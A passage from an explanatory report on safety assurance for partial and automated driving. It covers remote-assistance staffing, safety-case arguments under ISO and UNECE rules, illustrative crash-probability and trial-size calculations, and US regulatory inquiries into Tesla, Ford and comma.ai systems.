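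| Staff on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 36 seconds |
| 35 | 4% | 18 seconds |
| 40 | 0.4% | 12 seconds |

Thirty-five people would no longer be sufficient if a power cut turned off the traffic lights and 400 cars requested help at once. Answering all 400 requests would take about 34 minutes if the staff did nothing else, and at least an hour if the other 600 cars kept making requests at the usual rate. The assumption that requests are independent fails in this case, and a few extra staff would not make up for it.

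SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that a large power outage in San Francisco left many robotaxis stopped in busy streets. SlashGear saw this as a sign that Waymo depends on a good internet connection. Waymo can move work between four remote assistance sites if one fails, but that does not help if the cars lose their connection or all need help at once. Zoox says it can reduce the number of robotaxis available when its staff are overloaded, which limits new demand on them but does not free cars that are already stuck.

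The number of vehicles per remote staff member is also easy to misread. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Human Progress cites this as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts it with China's former requirement of roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles.

The ratio rules out 70 people steering the whole fleet, but they could still be answering frequent requests for help. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer 8,400 an hour, about one for every 3 miles driven. The real rate may be far lower, but we cannot tell that from the staffing figures.

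### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters from February and March 2026 with their follow-up answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | Shift | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | 12 hours | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
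| Motional | No | Not stated | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | Not stated | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | About 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | About 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | Not stated | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven disclosed how often its staff intervene. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent, but these shares do not show how many requests there were. Waymo wrote in its letter that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the vehicle resolves most questions itself before an answer arrives. It did not give the longest waits, which matter most when many cars need help.

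Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance, but the letter includes no measure of how good the advice was. Without such data, it is hard to judge whether Aurora's 12-hour shifts are worse than May Mobility's shorter ones with frequent breaks.

Senator Markey has called for federal oversight of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An opinion piece, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), argues that regulators should know what remote staff may authorise, how companies log those authorisations and how quickly they can withdraw that authority.

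### Can the vehicle wait for help?

An automated vehicle can safely wait for remote help if nobody would get hurt should no one respond. Aurora requires its trucks to protect themselves and others when no remote assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. In the Tempe crash, a person needed to intervene within a few seconds, and the car had not requested help. A vehicle that can fail this way needs an attentive person in the driver's seat, because a remote assistant probably wouldn't understand the situation in time.

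A stopped vehicle may still be in danger, depending on where it stopped. Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car fully onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. By February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training, but the tool's existence shows that the company expects a car might occasionally stop partly in a live lane. Tesla likewise says remote driving lets it move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it.

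A robotaxi can also block an ambulance without endangering its own passengers. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Streetsblog USA reports that NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. It also cites an IIHS study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but notes that crash statistics don't include this kind of obstruction.

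An assessor can test a claim that a vehicle can wait safely by cutting the link while the vehicle is moving, while it is following remote advice, and while someone is driving it remotely. The assessor should then ask how long the vehicle could stay where it stops before it endangered anyone, and compare that with the longest wait during a shared outage. In the staffing example, that wait was an hour or more. If a vehicle might stop on a level crossing or outside a fire station, the company has to ensure that it can move away without help, keep it away from such places, or have someone nearby who can move it in time.

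## Building the safety case

Good camera tests, prompt warnings and months of recordings are not enough to make a convincing argument that drivers will avoid crashes. The worked example below builds such an argument for an imaginary partial automation feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The feature monitors drivers' eyes, warns them when they look away and stops the car if they don't respond. Like the Ford system in San Antonio, it does not brake reliably for stationary vehicles at high speed, so the driver has to brake for them.

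The top claim is that the car is no more likely to cause serious harm with the feature on than with a person driving it in similar conditions. This follows Regulation 171, in which UNECE defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The maker therefore needs crash figures for manual driving to judge whether its own are too high.

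### Five claims and the doubts about them

The top claim divides into five smaller ones.

| Claim | Best evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The driver understands the role | Weeks after purchase, ordinary buyers know that the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle | In the track experiments, some drivers who had learned the system's limits still expected the car to act |
| The car detects disengagement | Detection rates on the road, broken down by driver, eyewear and lighting | The camera may miss a daydreaming driver, or a phone held in line with the road |
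| Warnings restore useful attention | Over several months, buyers look up, keep looking and notice what is ahead | A driver can clear a warning with a glance and go back to the screen |
| The driver can then avoid the hazard | Drivers avoid a surprise obstacle after a long, faultless drive | In the track experiments, 28 per cent hit it, most of them without looking away in the last 5 seconds |
| Otherwise, the car reaches a safer state | Track tests of the stopping manoeuvre, with estimates of where the car would stop | The stop may begin as late as 18 seconds after the driver looks away |

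The top claim could be false even if all five claims were true. Suppose a stopped vehicle comes into view. An attentive driver needs to understand their role and avoid the obstacle. If the driver is distracted and the camera detects it, the driver needs a useful warning and enough time to act on it. If the driver has collapsed, the car has to detect this and stop before it reaches the obstacle. But if the driver is distracted and the camera misses it, the car neither warns the driver nor stops. None of the five claims covers this case, so the maker needs either a sixth claim, that the car avoids the hazard by itself, or an estimate of how often such cases will end in a crash.

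Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) expose gaps like this with a "side claim", a statement of why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. Here the side claim would be that every driver who meets the hazard is protected by at least one of the five claims, which is false. Diagrams often omit side claims to save space, but a real safety case has to state and justify them.

They also sort reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as recordings of drivers returning to their phones within seconds of each warning. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, drivers may have responded well to warnings because they knew they were on camera. A maker can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but a rebutting one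 usually requires changing the design or claiming less.

### What standards require makers to show about people

Several standards and methods help engineers find the claims they need. They cover different parts of the problem, and none covers all of it.

| Standard or method | What the maker has to consider about people |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, on faults in vehicle electronics | How likely the driver and others are to avoid harm when a fault creates a hazard |
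| ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a fault | Whether the system's limits, or foreseeable misuse, could cause harm |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Risks to and from everyone around the vehicle, including people who misuse it |
| SACE, from the University of York | Who is responsible for what, and whether a person can monitor the system and take over |
| Regulation 171's audit | Whether monitoring and warnings work, and whether the driver can control the results of the system's actions |
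| Regulation 185's safety case | Whether an automated driving system drives safely, and whether any user who has to take over is ready |

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that freezes, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a car that works as designed but does not brake for a stopped vehicle, or a driver who texts while supervising. An engineer who analysed only faults would miss the hazard behind the San Antonio crash, in which the cruise control worked as designed.

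According to Bloomfield and colleagues, UL 4600 sets objectives without prescribing exactly how to show that a product meets them. It focuses on vehicles that drive without a human supervisor, so for a hands-free feature it is more useful as a reminder of people and situations to consider than as support for a claim that the driver will supervise.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument into safety within the system's operating limits and safety outside them, where a person may have to take over. It warns of slow takeovers, poor monitoring and skills lost through lack of practice, but also of needless intervention. For instance, a driver who hasn't seen debris ahead might press the accelerator when the car slows for it, overriding a correct decision. A test that counts every intervention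 as a success would miss this error.

The audit in Regulation 171 comes closest to the worked example. The manufacturer has to give the authority evidence that the system's driver monitoring and warnings are effective. It must also list any operating limits the system cannot detect, and justify why this does not make the system unsafe. If the hands-free feature cannot tell when a stopped vehicle is ahead, much of the safety case will have to consist of that justification.

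The authority then checks situations where the driver may have to step in, such as when an object is hard for the system to detect. It also simulates a failure in at least one electronic unit, but UNECE tells it not to simulate failures in several units at once. A manufacturer that wants to know how combined failures affect drivers has to test those combinations itself.

Regulation 185 would apply only if the maker turned the feature into an automated driving system. Its companion global regulation requires a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that it sets no single performance figure. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft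 approved in January 2026 requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 171 compares the car with a manually driven vehicle but does not specify how good the driver is. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers would be an easier standard to meet than a competent and careful driver.

The maker must also have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, as UN News (2026) reports. Such a system consists of the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. Under Regulation 171, these procedures include assigning responsibilities, measuring safety performance and keeping staff informed, and they extend to suppliers. Unlike the safety case, the audit concerns the company rather than the vehicle, and a company with excellent procedures could still be wrong about what drivers will do.

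Assessors will have to interpret these duties. GlobalAutoRegs lists guidance dated 13 November 2026 that covers the structure of the safety case and the system's interactions with its users.

### Why controllability is hard to judge when control is shared

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and for controllability. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. For a hazard that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, the level depends on controllability.

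| Controllability | Share of drivers or other road users able to avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult or impossible to control | Less than 90% | D |

A manufacturer that overestimates how well drivers can deal with a fault can therefore justify less rigorous engineering. This makes faults more likely, so drivers are more likely to have to deal with one.

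These ratings rest largely on expert judgement. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) explains that this worked reasonably well while cars changed slowly and the driver was always in control and aware of the road. For example, engineers might decide that a faulty engine must not exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. In that second the car gains about 5 km/h of extra speed, and a driver who is pressing the accelerator can release it.

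In a hands-free car, the driver's feet may be off the pedals and the driver isn't demanding any particular acceleration, so a limit defined by the driver's demand means little. Monkhouse proposes describing hazards by what someone outside the car could observe, such as the car following another vehicle too closely.

The same steering fault could deserve a controllability rating of C1 if the driver's hands are on the wheel and C3 if they are not. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If a fault pushes it sideways at 1 metre per second squared, it reaches the line in about 1.3 seconds. A driver who is already steering will probably feel this and correct it. A driver with their hands in their lap first has to notice the movement, realise that the car is wrong and reach for the wheel.

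UNECE lists limiting the system's steering as one way to keep its actions controllable. If the fault could push the car sideways at only a quarter of that rate, the driver would have about 2.5 seconds. But a system with such weak steering might not manage sharper bends.

A new feature can also undermine older ratings. Monkhouse gives the example of lane keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts. A driver who needs this help has probably lost track of the road, but engineers may have assumed an attentive driver when they rated a loss of power steering. The maker of a hands-free feature should therefore recheck the ratings of the brakes, steering and engine, even if it has not changed those systems.

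Monkhouse adapts a widely used method of hazard analysis by treating the person and the automation as sharing each driving task, whereas the standard method treats the person as an operator who gives commands to the machine. The adapted method adds two causes of accidents. One is misunderstanding an event, as when a driver sees a stopped car and assumes the automation has seen it too. The other is choosing the wrong response, such as braking when only steering would avoid a crash. The carmaker then writes a safety requirement for each scenario and uses the same scenarios to test the car.

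This would have pointed the maker to the drivers in the track experiments who watched the obstacle and did nothing. But Monkhouse presents the method as a proof of concept. Monkhouse did most of the case studies alone, and one with engineers at the self-driving company Oxbotica. The method can show how an accident might happen but does not estimate how often.

### Multiplying the chances

To estimate how often the feature will fail, a maker might start with four illustrative figures. The car meets a hazard that needs the driver once in every 10,000 hours of use. The driver is disengaged 10 per cent of the time, and the camera misses 20 per cent of these lapses. A disengaged driver who gets no warning fails to avoid the hazard half the time. Then:

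crashes per hour = 1/10,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1/1,000,000

The figure of one crash per million hours counts only crashes involving drivers whom the camera missed. Suppose 5 per cent of attentive drivers and 20 per cent of disengaged drivers who were warned also fail to avoid the hazard. The car meets 100 such hazards in a million hours.

| Driver's state | Hazards met | Chance of failing to avoid | Crashes |
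|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Disengaged, with a warning | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Disengaged, with no warning | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| All drivers | 100 | | 7.1 |

The total is about seven times the first estimate, and most of the crashes involve attentive drivers. A perfect camera would reduce the total only to 6.5, while a car that could brake by itself for half of these hazards would reduce it to about 3.6. On these figures, the maker would do better to improve the automatic braking than the camera.

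The 5 per cent failure rate for attentive drivers may be too low. If 28 per cent of them failed, as in the two track experiments without automatic braking, they alone would have about 25 crashes. Those experiments do not give a rate for public roads, but they suggest that the failure rate for attentive drivers is the figure to measure most carefully.

### When one cause raises several chances

Multiplying separate averages can also understate the risk, because alcohol or sleepiness can affect every step. A drunk or sleepy driver is more likely to stop watching the road and less likely to avoid a hazard. The camera may also be more likely to miss the lapse, especially if it was designed to detect distraction. The next table again counts only drivers who get no warning, and assumes that impaired drivers account for 2 per cent of driving hours.

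| | Disengaged | Camera misses the lapse | Driver fails to avoid the hazard | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired drivers | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Impaired drivers | 50% | 80% | 90% | 36 |
| Separate averages, multiplied | 10.8% | 21.2% | 50.8% | 1.2 |

The true rate for the fleet is 98 per cent of 1.0 plus 2 per cent of 36, or 1.7 crashes per million hours. This is about 40 per cent higher than the rate calculated from the separate averages, and the impaired drivers cause about 42 per cent of the crashes. If hazards were also twice as common in their hours on the road, perhaps because they drive more at night, the true rate would be about 2.4, twice the rate calculated from the averages.

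Multiplying the chances gives the right answer if the maker measures each one among the drivers who reach that step. In this fleet, 10.8 per cent of drivers are disengaged, the camera misses 25.6 per cent of those, and 61.6 per cent of the drivers it misses fail to avoid the hazard. The product is 1.7 per cent, which is the correct rate.

A maker cannot send drunk drivers onto a motorway to measure how often they avoid the hazard, but it can cautiously assume that impaired drivers missed by the camera never would. That assumption would raise the total only to 1.8, so the maker can use it and concentrate on measuring how often people drive impaired and how often the camera misses them.

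External conditions can also make several failures more likely at once. Low sun, for instance, may both dazzle the driver and interfere with the road-facing camera. An assessor should ask for separate results for such conditions.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose that 20 drivers face the surprise obstacle and all 20 avoid it. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be *p*²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.86. The trial therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 86 per cent, so as many as 14 per cent of drivers might still fail.

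Under ISO 26262's guidance, 20 successes out of 20 count as support for a C2 rating, which requires that at least 90 per cent of drivers can avoid harm. The trial alone does not prove that, so engineers also have to rely on their judgement.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

These figures allow for no failures. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent while allowing for one failure, the maker should plan for 473 trials. It should not run 299, see a failure and then add drivers until the result looks good, because this makes passing by luck more likely.

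The trials also have to be independent. Twenty people each avoiding the obstacle 15 times would give 300 successes, but nobody would be surprised after the first time. And 299 successes in daylight are only weak evidence that people would avoid an unlit car at night.

If the maker supports each of the five claims at 95 per cent confidence, its confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75 per cent. For at least 95 per cent confidence in all five, it would need 99 per cent confidence in each. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent would then take 459 trials without a failure instead of 299.

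Few makers will put that many people in front of surprise obstacles for every hazard, so they are likely to turn to simulators.

### How far simulator results carry over

Simulator trials are better for comparing designs than for predicting how often drivers will crash. Suppose 12 of 100 people fail to take over with one warning and 24 of 100 with another. People in a simulator know they cannot get hurt, but this affects both groups, so the comparison is reasonable evidence for the first warning. It does not show that 12 per cent of drivers would fail to take over on a motorway.

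UNECE allows simulation for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or road, but the manufacturer must show that the simulation's results agree with physical tests. This is fairly straightforward for a simulated car, because engineers can compare its braking distance with a real car's. A simulated driver is harder to check. A model that assumes drivers brake 2 seconds after seeing an obstacle leaves out those who see it but don't brake because they expect the car to stop, and comparing braking distances would not reveal this omission.

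The maker could run the same surprise event in a simulator and on a track, with similar drivers and an equally long, uneventful drive beforehand. If failures were common on the track but rare in the simulator, the maker should not use the simulator's failure rate in its calculations. If the two failure rates were similar, the maker could use the simulator with more confidence for similar events, such as the same obstacle in rain. It would still need new evidence for a different task, such as taking over in a bend.

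A failed simulator test should count for more than a successful one, because people who know they are in an experiment may be waiting for something to go wrong. The simulator itself may have caused the failure, for example because people cannot feel the car braking, but the maker should investigate before dismissing it.

### Who should challenge the case

The engineers who built the feature should not be the only people to judge whether its risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers usually make this decision, while the vehicle's occupants and other road users bear the risk. Some of those exposed, such as road workers beside a motorway, gain nothing from someone else's hands-free driving, so the maker should document and communicate its reasons for accepting the risk.

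Regulation 171 requires regular independent audits within the company, but these check whether staff follow the procedures, so someone also has to challenge the safety case's argument. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case, which tries to show that a claim is false. They tested their own templates in workshops with outside experts.

For the hands-free feature, the challengers could start from a crash in which a sober driver, looking straight ahead, hits a stopped lorry at 130 km/h. The camera was working, and no warning was due. The driver either did not understand their role or could not avoid the lorry in time, so the maker has to show why its evidence rules out both explanations. A second counter-case could start from a driver reading a phone held in front of the windscreen.

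The challengers should include a specialist in human behaviour who has no stake in the launch date, and someone who reads customers' complaints. They need access to the raw recordings and the right to choose some tests without telling the design team in advance. The maker should record each objection and its answer, and decide before seeing the results which findings would make it change the feature.

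### When to restrict the feature or stop relying on the driver

If a claim fails only in some conditions, the maker can prevent the feature from being used in them, but only if the car can recognise those conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot measure rainfall precisely, so it treats the fastest automatic wiper setting as its limit. The wipers reach this setting before the rain becomes too heavy for the feature, which makes the limit conservative.

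Restrictions also make the mode change more often. On a showery day, the hands-free feature might switch on and off every few minutes, and the driver could lose track of whether the car is steering at each change. The maker could keep the feature unavailable until the rain has stayed light for some time. The maker should then test whether drivers notice each time the feature switches off.

If the feature prevents other crashes, for example by keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, restricting its use loses some of that benefit. Because the top claim compares the feature with manual driving, the maker may count this benefit, but only after measuring it. The maker should also report the effects on its customers and on other road users separately, so that a drop in minor injuries inside the car does not hide a rise in deaths outside it.

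Some hazards leave too little time for any restriction on the driver's behaviour to help. If the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stopped car 3 seconds away, a warning given after the driver has looked away for 5 seconds may be too late. The maker then has to withdraw the claim that the driver will avoid the crash, and instead rely on the car to brake by itself from a speed at which it can stop in time. If that is impossible, the maker should not offer hands-free driving on that road.

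## Checking the safety case against use on the road

The worked example assumed that drivers would be disengaged 10 per cent of the time and that the camera would miss a fifth of their lapses. Before release, figures like these come from a few hundred volunteers at best. Once customers are driving the car, the maker can compare its assumptions with what happens on the road, and has to revise the safety case if they are wrong.

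### What to record, and how it can mislead

| Measure | Assumption it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | Drivers mostly keep watching | It also falls if the camera misses more lapses, or if drivers learn to look up just before an alert |
| Time to respond to an alert | Warnings restore attention | A glance counts as a response, whatever the driver does next |
| Lockouts | Few drivers keep ignoring warnings | The number depends on how many warnings the maker tolerates |
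| Takeovers | Drivers step in when necessary | The count includes needless takeovers and leaves out necessary ones that never happened |
| Near misses | Drivers act with time to spare | The car may not record a hazard that its sensors missed |
| Crashes | The feature is no more dangerous than manual driving | Serious crashes are rare, and the maker may not hear of them |
| Hours of use | None by itself, but every rate depends on it | A total hides who was driving, and on what roads |

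Drivers' response times to alerts can look good just before a crash. The NTSB found that the driver in Philadelphia received an eyes-off-road alert 26 seconds before the impact, and that the car's system classified her as attentive in the last 5 seconds. The manufacturer would probably count that alert as a success in its statistics.

Records of hands on the wheel have a similar weakness. NHTSA studied crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot ran into emergency vehicles. CNN reported that in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. Some of these drivers may have grabbed the wheel only when they saw the danger, but a maker that counted hands on the wheel as engagement would have classed all 37 as engaged.

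The average alert rate can fall even if no driver's behaviour has improved. Suppose 90 of 100 owners get one alert an hour, the other ten get 20, and all of them drive for the same time. The average is 2.9 alerts an hour. If the ten stop using the feature because the alerts annoy them, the average falls to 1, although the other 90 drive exactly as before. A maker should therefore follow the same drivers over time.

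Alert counts leave out any lapses in attention that the camera misses. To estimate how many there are, the maker needs people to review video from consenting drivers, including randomly chosen moments when the software rated the driver attentive.

### Crashes the maker does not hear about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterwards, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford then reported both to NHTSA, as US rules require. Its cars send some data to the company, but not whether an airbag has deployed. The car in Philadelphia called the emergency services automatically, but did not send Ford data showing whether BlueCruise was on.

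The cars' own records also had gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer saved nothing from the crash, and investigators could not determine why. The continuous BlueCruise data that Ford received stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, Ford received no continuous data from the trip, and the computer saved only 2 seconds of data from before the impact. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

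The US reporting duty comes from NHTSA's 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. As the NTSB describes it, a manufacturer must report a crash if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone went to hospital or an airbag deployed. The manufacturer has five days to report after learning of the crash.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such crashes and Ford 35. These counts are a poor guide to how dangerous the two systems are, because the companies learn of crashes differently. Tesla's cars themselves alerted the company to 83 per cent of its crashes, whereas Ford's did so for at most two of its 35. For all the other makers together, the NTSB's figures imply a share of about a quarter. The NTSB concluded that makers probably report too few crashes and that NHTSA's database does not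 show the full extent of the problem.

Tesla's reports have had problems too. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD* describes an audit that NHTSA began after Tesla took several months or more to report numerous crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it says it has fixed, according to The Verge. Outsiders also see only part of what makers submit. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla confirmed in its filing on the Missouri crash that driver assistance was engaged, but that parts of the filing were redacted.

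In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to notify their makers of reportable crashes, and to record when the automation was available and any alerts or faults. NHTSA does not have to comply, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding such data to crash recorders. The EU has required new models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, to have recorders that log the state of the car's safety systems. The rules do not mention partial automation by name, but the NTSB expects the recorders, in effect, to capture it.

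NHTSA has eased its crash-reporting order by dropping the monthly report for makers with nothing to report and cutting the number of fields makers must fill in. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending the order for another three years.

Under the 02 series of Regulation 171, makers report safety-critical events to the approval authority, which has already examined their claims about drivers and can check the reports against them. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, so it has no previously examined claims to check reports against. But it publishes most of the information it receives, which allowed the NTSB to compare makers. Under either system, a maker can report only what it knows, so an assessor should ask how the maker would have found out about a crash like the one in San Antonio.

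### What Tesla's recall changed

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and eventually looked at 956 crashes. It set aside more than half, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. InsideEVs gives NHTSA's breakdown of the other 467:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
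- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering assistance by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet.

The 211 collisions suggest that drivers failed to supervise the system, while the 111 look more like the mode confusion described earlier, which better monitoring of the driver's eyes would not prevent.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a feature that drivers could use freely. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

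On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The remedy for these cars, more than 2 million of them, was a software update. Teslarati lists the changes:

- more prominent visual alerts;
- a simpler way to switch the steering assistance on and off;
- extra checks when the driver switches it on, uses it away from controlled-access highways or approaches traffic lights and signs;
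- suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to show that they are attentive.

These changes all concern the driver and do not make the car better at avoiding a stopped vehicle, so the remedy worked only if drivers behaved differently.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it agreed that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. At the same time, it opened a second inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem, because of crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary test results. Hawkins reported at least 20 crashes with Autopilot engaged since the recall.

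Twenty crashes among 2 million cars do not show that the update failed, because the number means little without the distance those cars drove on Autopilot. The other concerns in NHTSA's letter to Tesla are more persuasive. The simpler way of switching on Autopilot was not the default in cars already on the road, so drivers had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity and timing of the attention checks and released other updates outside the recall, so a comparison of crashes before and after the recall would mix the effects of several changes. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this inquiry by early December 2026.

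### The inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also partial automation, despite its name. NHTSA has been investigating how it performs in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust, since October 2024. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal, before it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) dates the upgrade to 18 March 2026. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this stage typically comes before a possible recall.

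For assurance, the main question is whether the car warns the driver when its cameras no longer have a clear view. Glare may blind a camera while the driver can still see well, so the driver has no reason to suspect a problem. NHTSA (2026) is examining what Tesla's updated system can detect, how it warns the driver, and which cars have the update or could run it. It is also analysing six more recent incidents. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Tesla told regulators three of the original nine crashes would not have occurred with newer software. That claim does not cover the other six crashes.

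The latest step appears to be a 24-part demand for information that NHTSA sent on 2 July, with a response due by 12 August, according to Basenor's *NHTSA Demands Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' Doc* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry after Teslas ran red lights or drove against traffic with Full Self-Driving engaged. The agency listed 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, and 23 injuries. These cases are relevant to ETSC's objection to manoeuvres that the system initiates.

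A maker should not cite a closed inquiry as proof of safety. According to CNA, NHTSA said that closing its investigation of Tesla's remote parking feature in April 2026, after several software fixes, did not mean there was no defect.

### Automation that owners add themselves

Comma AI sells a device that owners can fit to more than 325 car models. The device runs openpilot, the open-source software in the cars that Wang and Zhou studied. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of about 30,000 of these devices after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the crashes injured 11 others.

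Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, quotes the document opening the investigation, in which the agency wrote that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". NHTSA has confirmed that the device was on or engaged in several of the crashes, but not in all five. Lambert also quotes Comma's advertising for "hands free driving for the car you already have". In the small print, Comma tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over.

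One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an unoccupied police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two back-seat passengers, according to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026). Comma warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control. As in the worked example, the driver has to brake for a hazard that the maker knows its system may miss.

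The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other people. Comma's device has a camera that monitors the driver for distraction and drowsiness, but someone who modifies the software can also change how it judges the driver. Evidence about Comma's official version may therefore not apply to such a car, and Toyota's own evidence probably covers neither version. NHTSA wants to know whether the other drivers were also using modified software, according to Castillo (2026) in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*.

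### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

The NTSB cites research that found that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes, but it considers the benefits of partial automation more questionable. Its main evidence is a 2024 study by the insurer-funded IIHS. The study compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 with partial automation to the same or similar vehicles that had only crash avoidance features. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, IIHS did not find a lower crash rate with partial automation, which it described as a convenience.

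Comparing similar cars rules out many other explanations, but the study could easily miss a modest effect because it compared cars with and without the feature, whether or not drivers were using it. If drivers used the feature for a tenth of their miles and it prevented a fifth of the crashes they would otherwise have had in those miles, their total crashes would fall by only about 2 per cent. The cars are also old by now. The study is good evidence against assuming a large benefit, but it does not show that current systems are useless or harmful.

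Makers often prefer to compare crashes per mile with the automation on and off. The rates in this table are invented, and on every type of road they are 20 per cent higher with the automation on.

| | Crashes per million miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles on other roads | Share of miles on motorways | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 1.0 | 4.0 | 30% | 3.1 |
| Automation | 1.2 | 4.8 | 95% | 1.4 |

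People use the automation mostly where crashes are rare, which makes it seem to prevent more than half of all crashes. Separating the road types only partly corrects for this. The commuters in Cooper and colleagues' study used automation less in heavy traffic and bad weather, so the hardest motorway miles would still count as manual.

A maker that compares its customers' crash rate with the national average may be comparing experienced drivers in new cars with everyone else, including teenagers in cars without automatic braking. If it counts only crashes in which an airbag deployed, it will look good beside a national figure that includes every collision the police recorded. It must also decide whether the person or the system was driving if the person grabbed the wheel a second before impact.

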